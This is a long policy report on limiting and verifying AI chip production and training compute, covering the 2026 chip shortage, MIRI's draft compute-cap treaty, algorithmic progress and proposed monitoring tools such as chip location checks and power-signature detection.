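In 2026 the AI industry ran short of chips even though it had almost unlimited money. TSMC's most advanced factories ran at or above their planned capacity, partly because the company put off maintenance. TSMC's head said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Customers have booked all of its newest production capacity through 2028, and even a planned factory in Arizona that it hasn't started building.

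The shortage arose because TSMC and the big memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They had overbuilt after the pandemic and were afraid of doing it again. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so they couldn't catch up when demand rose sharply. TSMC expects supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

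Smaller accidents have had similarly long effects. Branwen describes a voltage dip at a Toshiba memory factory in 2010 that lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. After floods hit a hub of hard-drive production in Thailand in 2011, prices took about two years to return to their earlier level, though mergers among the manufacturers may also have kept them high.

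Because fabs take years to build, closing them would limit chip production for some time even if an agreement collapsed. But a ban on building new fabs would have little effect for the first few years, because those that could open in that time are already under construction.

### Old chips, phones and factories outside the agreement

A halt to production would leave developers with an enormous stock of chips. Suppose one developer controlled 1% of Nvidia's output for 2026, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, those chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times as much as was used in the main training stage of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1.

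Krueger proposes buying such chips back, but governments would have to find them, and their owners might want a high price. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip several years old, costs more now than it did a few years ago, and that Meta plans to keep some older data centres running longer than it had intended.

Even without buybacks, a halt would leave the world with far less computing power than it would otherwise have. AI chip production, measured in computing power, has been more than tripling each year. If it kept tripling, chips made in the three years after 2026 would add 39 times as much computing power as those made in 2026. The shortage makes that rate hard to sustain, but even with slower growth, a halt would prevent a large increase.

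Ordinary electronics share factories with AI chips, so closing those factories would also reduce the supply of phones and computers. Limiting AI products while leaving the factories open would mostly help ordinary electronics. AI companies have outbid other buyers for memory, and some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Analysts expect the shortage to shrink the market for personal computers by 11% in 2026 and for smartphones by 13%. A gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a ban on HBM would free production capacity for phones and computers.

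HBM has few uses outside AI chips and other high-performance processors. Only a handful of companies buy it, all of them designers of such chips, and CNAS proposes that exporters should sell it only to approved ones. Restricting HBM is the most precise way to intervene in the supply chain, but designers can work around it. Huawei's Ascend 950PR appears to use something closer to ordinary memory, which supplies data half as fast as the HBM in its predecessor. The chip is therefore best suited to processing a model's input and less suited to generating the answer. Inspectors would also have to check what each factory was making, because a plant that stayed open for phone chips could return to AI chips much sooner than anyone could build a new plant.

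The hardest problem is a producer outside the agreement. If TSMC stopped making AI chips and China didn't, Huawei could charge almost any price. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is nearly four times the 230,000 H100-equivalents in the example above, so even a weak chip industry could support very large training runs.

An outsider would struggle to expand, though. Chinese factories still depend on foreign equipment and Japanese photoresist, and the allies could cut off more of both. A bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026 would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to show progress on tightening their controls before the United States acted on its own. A secret fab is still unlikely, as Branwen argued. It would need ultra-clean rooms, huge amounts of power and water, and machines from suppliers whom governments can watch.

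He was also encouraged that nuclear weapons had spread to far fewer countries than people expected in the 1940s. He thought governments could suppress the most advanced version of a technology more easily than a crude one. This is less reassuring for AI, since developers have already trained powerful models on chips that are now old. He thought China was unlikely to join any such agreement, because its government depends on economic growth and distrusts international rules. Without China, a halt would probably slow AI for some years, but it would also make Huawei the world's main supplier of new AI chips.

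## What would a cap on AI training forbid, and how long would it work?

A compute cap would forbid developers from using more than a set number of operations to train a new model, even on chips they already have. They could go on running finished models.

### Why count operations?

A cap on training forbids large models, though forbidding dangerous ones would make more sense. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would also prefer that, but they point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model may be too late. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and that a government has no way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

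Compute is easier to regulate because developers have to plan it. They choose the number of parameters and tokens, and can calculate the total compute from these by multiplication. Inspectors can compare that total with the number of chips and how long they run. Training also needs far more hardware than running a model. Barnett says a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

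Arms-control treaties have relied on similar substitutes. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. This limit hindered work on the largest warheads without requiring anyone to judge what a new design was for.

### Two draft treaties

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed an early version of the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It had two limits. Anyone who used more than 10²¹ FLOP to develop a system would have to show that they were following safety rules, which might include outside audits and risk assessments. States would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for either civilian or military purposes. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the treaty as written would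 have made it illegal even to keep a copy of that model.

Miotti expected both limits to fall as methods improved and wanted governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. An international agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that people could build superintelligence safely.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, and that MIRI summarised in May 2026, keeps the 10²⁴ limit but lets people continue using existing models. It is much more detailed and would begin with the United States and China.

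| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with monitoring and prior approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
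| Research that would advance general AI or help people evade the limits | Controlled or forbidden |

A developer who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP would have to hand over the code and data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an approved list. A technical body set up by the agreement could exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars from the limits, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

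The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training a model gets after its main training stage. It exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them were free to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they could try to stop people from improving them much.

The research rules would forbid work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and methods for training one model across many sites. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching this research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

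The technical body would test the models still allowed to be trained, and could propose lower limits if those models became too capable. In an emergency, its head could change a limit immediately for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

Placing some well-known models against the limits shows how strict they are.

| Model | Approximate training compute | Would MIRI's draft allow it? |
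|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | Yes, without approval |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Yes, with approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 6 × 10²⁴ in its main stage | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 10²⁵ | No |
| Largest published estimate for any model | 5 × 10²⁶ | No |

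Under the cap, Microsoft could have trained a model with the same 35 billion active parameters, but on fewer than 5 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they would expect to be dangerous, partly because training methods may improve.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on clusters is there to make secret training slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves well under that. If 16 of them run at 40% of their peak, they do:

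16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day

The chips would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues instead assume that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run at 50% of their peak speed. The cluster would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with $500,000 and two years to wait could therefore reach the cap without owning an illegal cluster, although the training itself would become illegal after the first week.

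Several small clusters working together could get there sooner. Ten clusters running at the slower of the two speeds would need six months. This is difficult with ordinary training because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and most internet connections are too slow. But researchers have developed methods that let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, and leading AI companies keep publishing improvements.

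To block this route, MIRI's draft would limit memory as well as speed. A cluster would count as too large if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a site at that limit could hold a model with about 80 billion parameters. The limit would prevent the simplest kind of shared training for the largest models, but not for models of the size many developers use today.

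### How fast better methods wear a cap away

Algorithmic progress would weaken a cap even if nobody cheated. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so the models they could train under a fixed limit would keep getting better. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens.

The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold reduction each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold a year for modern models.

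The highest serious estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a set of tests, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

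This method can go badly wrong with so few models on each line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version could produce a rate of 5¹² a year, by taking a model that needed a fifth of the compute of one released a month earlier and assuming the same drop every month. Readers of the full post about the 60-fold estimate objected that newer developers tune their models to do well on popular tests, and that the test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also tend to spend more compute on each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

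Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece by a contributor to several of these estimates, guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year. The 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times, and the author admits the guess might change from day to day. A simple comparison in the same piece suggests a lower rate of two to five times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a well-known test of general knowledge.

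These differences matter a great deal for a cap. The largest published estimate of training compute is 500 times MIRI's limit. If methods become *g* times more efficient each year, a developer who obeyed the limit could match that model after:

years = ln(500) / ln(*g*)

The last column below shows the same calculation for a training run of 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval and would use 1/50,000 of the compute used to train the largest model.

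| Yearly saving (*g*) | Years until a run at the 10²⁴ cap matches the largest model | Years until an unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Superintelligence may take more compute than today's largest model did, but nobody knows how much more. If it would take ten times as much with present methods, then at the threefold rate, reaching it under the cap would take about two years longer than matching that model. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about seven months longer.

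Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they can do so much faster than inspectors can learn to enforce it. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, governments would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to keep permitted models from improving. By then they would be banning runs that 16 chips can finish in 18 days, so they would have to shrink the permitted clusters too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train. At the same rate of progress, about 1,000 would be enough two years later. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can easily find a site with 100,000 chips but may struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

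*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering the limit whenever somebody reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. If progress is fast, that would work better than Miotti's annual conference, because a 16-fold improvement could happen between meetings.

### Would a cap slow the research too?

All those rates come from years when developers could use as much compute as they could afford. Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might also slow algorithmic progress.

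*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute was used to invent 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been invented with no more than the compute that trained GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concluded that a cap alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

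His figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work showing that an idea still helped in a much larger model. The compute used to develop new ideas has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But MIRI's limits apply to each training run, not to a researcher's total compute, so a laboratory could still run many small experiments.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect a bigger effect. They replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about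 8 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

The benefit of some improvements grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such improvements, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may have come from using a few ideas in ever larger runs, which a cap would prevent.

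These findings conflict less than they seem to. All the experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. MIRI's limits on compute would let anyone run those experiments without permission. A cap might therefore do little to stop people from having good ideas, but it would stop them from using those ideas at the scale where they help most.

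Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that for small training runs, all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If progress under a cap were that slow, it would take around 15 years to make up a factor of 500. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because their largest experiments used about a million times less compute than MIRI's cap allows, and they left out most of the gains from better data and post-training. Epoch AI's author thinks better data is the best explanation for why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

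Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions would be easier to enforce on big projects than on small ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that the number of people essential to the most advanced models is probably in the hundreds. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a few of them with ordinary computers might be able to develop a quite different kind of AI. It might need so little compute that a cap would be useless.

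### What happens when the cap ends

Some critics of a pause expect AI to advance more abruptly once it ends. While the cap was in force, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and developers could then use all of them at once when it was lifted. This hardware overhang would leave people less time to study each new generation of AI before the next one arrived.

Training compute could jump sharply when a cap ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the hardware available for one run kept growing at that pace during a three-year cap, developers could afterwards train a model with 125 times the compute of the old record and more than 60,000 times the amount the cap had allowed. Any methods that work best at large scale would also show their full benefit for the first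 time.

Other technologies offer some evidence, though none is a close match. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. Soviet weapons laboratories stayed open during the pause, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, it carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. One was of a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as any tested before.

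American cars didn't leap ahead after an interruption. Manufacturers stopped making them for civilians in early 1942, and after the war most began by selling slightly altered 1942 models. Output soon passed its pre-war level, but the cars weren't much more advanced, because the engineers had spent the war working on weapons. Skyscrapers didn't leap ahead either. The Depression and the war helped the Empire State Building keep its height record for almost 40 years, and the building that beat it was only 9% taller.

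AI itself has had at least one jump of this kind. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network on two ordinary gaming chips and won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best team. There had been no ban on training, but chips like those had been on sale since 2010, before someone found out how to use them well.

These cases suggest that a jump is more likely if people keep the equipment and go on preparing. MIRI's draft would restrict both: it bans much of the relevant research, and it lets the United States and China agree on an annual limit for chip production so that countries don't build up a stockpile. Even without that limit, fewer companies would want to buy chips for training, though many would still want them for running models.

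Governments could also raise the cap in steps. Nine doublings would take it from 10²⁴ FLOP to the amount of compute used to train the largest model so far. At one doubling every six months, this would take four and a half years, and governments could stop if something went wrong. Even a sudden jump would not necessarily leave AI more advanced than it would have been without a cap. A delay followed by a jump is worse for people who hope to learn about safety by watching each model closely, but better for those who think safety depends on theory they don't have yet.

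A gradual end requires the agreement to survive that long. If it collapsed, a country could start training on the chips that had been running existing models. Scher and colleagues considered closing the chip industry and getting rid of existing chips, which might force a country that broke away to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing everything useful that AI chips do. In their draft, they instead ask a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters or disable them. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

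The prospect of a cap might also cause some of the stockpiling the cap is meant to prevent. Barnett warns that countries that expect a ban may hoard chips while they still can.

### Running models instead of training them

A cap on training doesn't limit the compute people use to run models (inference). MIRI sees this as an advantage because the public could keep the AI it already has. But AI could still become more capable in several ways.

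The simplest way to make up for less training is to let a model work on each problem for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can run a model with a tenth of the compute if they use 10 to 100 times more to train it. If the same tradeoff held in reverse, a model trained with 500 times less compute could catch up by using 22 to 500 times as much on each answer. No one has shown that the tradeoff holds over such a wide range, and a weaker model may be unable to solve some problems however long it runs. Barnett points out that inference on a dangerous scale might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

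The line between running a model and training it is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to favour the attempts that worked. Producing the attempts takes the same kind of computing as answering a user's questions. Developers can also run a large model to write training material for a smaller one. If inspectors left this computing out of the count, developers could do far more training than the cap seems to permit, but to include it, inspectors would have to know what every large model's output was for.

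The most serious problem would be a model that could do AI research, because it might find better training methods without breaking the cap, and restrictions on human researchers wouldn't stop it. MIRI therefore wants a cap in place before such a model exists. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence just by running. That claim is harder to defend now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If governments adopted the agreement today, they would probably have to monitor how people use the best existing models as well as how they train new ones.

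## How could the world's AI computing be monitored?

Parties to a limit on chips or training would need a way to verify that the others are keeping to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their operators claim, and that nobody is using large numbers of chips anywhere else. Looking for hidden chips resembles work that arms inspectors have done for decades, but checking what a rival's chips are computing is new, and most of the tools for it are still designs or laboratory tests.

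The table follows a chip from the factory to its daily work.

| Check | What it can detect | What someone would have to build | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration at the factory | New chips that leave the plant unrecorded | An international register, and monitoring inside chip plants | Proposed |
| Records of sale | Buyers who hold more chips than they declare | A shared database that covers past sales | Companies hold records; no shared database |
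| Location checks | Chips outside their approved country or site | Trusted servers in many countries, and software for the chips | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Declared data centres | Large sites missing from the official list | A register of sites, checked against satellite and power data | Proposed; satellites already see large sites |
| Inspectors on site | Missing chips, extra chips and tampering | Trained staff, cameras and seals | Routine in nuclear plants; proposed for AI |
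| Checks on use | Forbidden training | Sensors, network recorders or new chip features | Prototypes and designs |

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

In MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the plants that make its processor and memory to the data centre that installs it. A plant that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only two or three TSMC plants make most AI chips, and because an AI chip's large memory makes it easy to distinguish from a phone chip. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing vehicles and sometimes X-raying them. A chip is much easier to carry out of a factory than a missile, so inspectors would have to work inside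 the plant.

Each country would have 120 days to list every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. To catch omissions, investigators could compare the list with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell.

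The records would be least useful for chips that smugglers had already moved. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have probably taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, but don't show how they got that range. The estimate that Feith cited, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, falls within it. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where they could be found, but a register would still start with an uncertainty of about a million chips. A cluster of 660,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach MIRI's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour.

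### Asking a chip where it is

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The server times the exchange, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = (speed of light × time for the round trip) / 2

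A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. The method also can't show who is renting the chip or what they are doing with it.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Nvidia now has a commercial product, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where chips are. Nvidia first presented it as an optional tool for monitoring a data centre's performance, temperature and power use. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider push on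 export controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 2% of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans to visit customers to check that the chips are still there, but hasn't announced any penalties.

Older chips are harder to track. Nvidia offers electronic proof of a chip's identity through Fleet Intelligence for its two newest generations but not for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Chips that lack tracking software would also need updates, which some owners would refuse to install. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of tracking to work better against individuals and smugglers than against a determined government.

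### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. That version doesn't force companies to add location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows periodic audits at the customer's site as an alternative to electronic tracking. However, supporters on the House's China committee said the bill would require location verification, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require the security mechanisms, and chipmakers would have to report credible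 information about diverted chips.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections might be predictable, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. This criticism is fair, because an audit the customer expects is much weaker evidence than a random one.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December. In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, although the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* then reported, citing anonymous sources, that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress still had to vote, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

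Chipmakers have opposed the bill mainly on technical grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia has decided to require some customers to use tracking software, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for new chips.

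A second objection is that customers will buy elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he fears the same will happen with chips. Beijing may encourage customers to switch. Tom's Hardware reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia for questioning about the verification functions in its chips.

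Even a strict version of the law would provide only part of the monitoring a treaty needs. It covers chips that American companies send abroad, so it would give China no information about chips in the United States.

### Finding data centres and getting inside

Large data centres are hard to hide because they take up a lot of land, have their own substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use about 70 megawatts before cooling. The next table combines that figure with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly a cluster could reach the training cap and how soon governments could register it.

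| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily inspectors could find it | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | With difficulty | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

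Satellites are very useful for finding clusters of the two largest sizes, less useful for clusters of 1,000 chips, and useless for smaller ones. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. Governments would depend on sales records, informants and undercover police work to find clusters that small. The 1,000-chip cluster is the most worrying, because it could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks and inspectors can't count on seeing it from outside.

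MIRI's draft would therefore move small clusters into a manageable number of monitored buildings. Their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, install cameras and seal equipment so that nobody could open it unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, but nobody has adapted such equipment to AI data centres on that scale. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably refuse to sign an agreement otherwise, but rivals would trust these sites least.

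A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the treaty's council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, the inspectors could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do with nuclear inspections.

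### Telling permitted use from forbidden training

The hardest step is telling whether chips are training a model or running one, because both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers and the same chips can do either. An inspector who read all the code and data could tell the difference, but would also see users' conversations, the company's model and perhaps military secrets.

One option is to make large-scale training impractical by allowing only slow cables between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, at least with the methods of 2025, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for users but would struggle to train a large one. Inspectors could enforce this limit without access to anybody's data. The limit will become less reliable if researchers find ways to train with less communication, and it would also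 hinder some large models that need fast connections just to run.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a more flexible scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works roughly like this:

1. Governments track AI chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large unregistered stock.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a "fingerprint" of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the model changed but doesn't reveal the model itself.
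3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at several stages.
4. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run produced each one.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats randomly chosen parts of that run. If the results match, the record is probably honest.

The computer in the last step would report only whether the run obeyed the rules, so the inspectors wouldn't need to see the data. They could also limit their work by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden run uses 10,000 of a million registered chips, or 1%. If inspectors check 460 chips at random, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰) of including at least one from that run. For a run on 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 4,600 to have the same chance. Repeating 1% of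 a training run adds roughly 1% to its computing bill, or $1 million for a run that cost $100 million.

Shavit's scheme depends on software inside the chip that the chip's owner can't alter, and current chips aren't secure enough for that. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider equipment outside the chip. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and power meters could show how hard the chips are working. Inspectors could then do "compute accounting", which means checking that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips did. When inspectors rerun a job, they have to allow for small differences in the output, because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input.

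Compute accounting has to be very precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed does about 10²⁵ FLOP a month. If inspectors can account for only 90% of that, the remaining 10% is enough for a training run at MIRI's cap. At a site ten times larger, 1% would be enough.

### What researchers have tested

Several groups have tried to recognise training from its physical signs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce without slowing down. The researchers taught a program to recognise training using more than 1,400 labelled records from 93 training jobs, 40 jobs that ran models and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. They had disguised 59 of the training jobs, which makes the test more realistic than one with only honest users. Another tool, WAVE, identifies types of model use with 87 to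 93% accuracy, but its measurements make programs take at least 13 times as long.

A chip's own readings are useful only if inspectors can trust the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the electric current going into an Nvidia H200 from outside the chip. The recordings cover training, running models and work unrelated to AI, with some of the training hidden among jobs declared as ordinary use of a model. All the recordings come from one chip, and false alarms would matter much more across a whole industry. If inspectors checked a million chips once an hour, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 24,000 false alarms a day. They could reduce that number by investigating only suspicious patterns that lasted for days or appeared on many chips at once.

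Measuring a whole building's power use would be cheaper than putting a sensor on every chip. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for that rhythm in simulated power data, because its authors had no measurements from a real data centre. Other computing work can produce similar patterns. Training by reinforcement learning may be especially hard to recognise, since much of it looks like ordinary use of a model.

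A classifier that works in a laboratory may fail in a data centre with different software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting inspectors briefly read the code while the operator runs its usual permitted jobs. The inspectors would record the power use and network traffic and train a classifier on them. They could then avoid reading the code again as long as later measurements matched the approved pattern. The operator would have good reason to keep its work close to that pattern, but inspectors would probably have to return after every major software update.

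Network recorders are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a schematic design for a device that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster in a form that both sides could trust.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Most of the ones that are ready help with monitoring or paperwork. The mechanisms a treaty needs most, including a counter for operations inside the chip and a reliable proof of what a developer trained, still require research.

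### What people could reveal

Using human sources takes much less preparation. A secret data centre would involve researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and nobody could enforce a confidentiality agreement against them.

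The United States may soon pay people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate has passed a bill that would give them 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The office of the bill's sponsor says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

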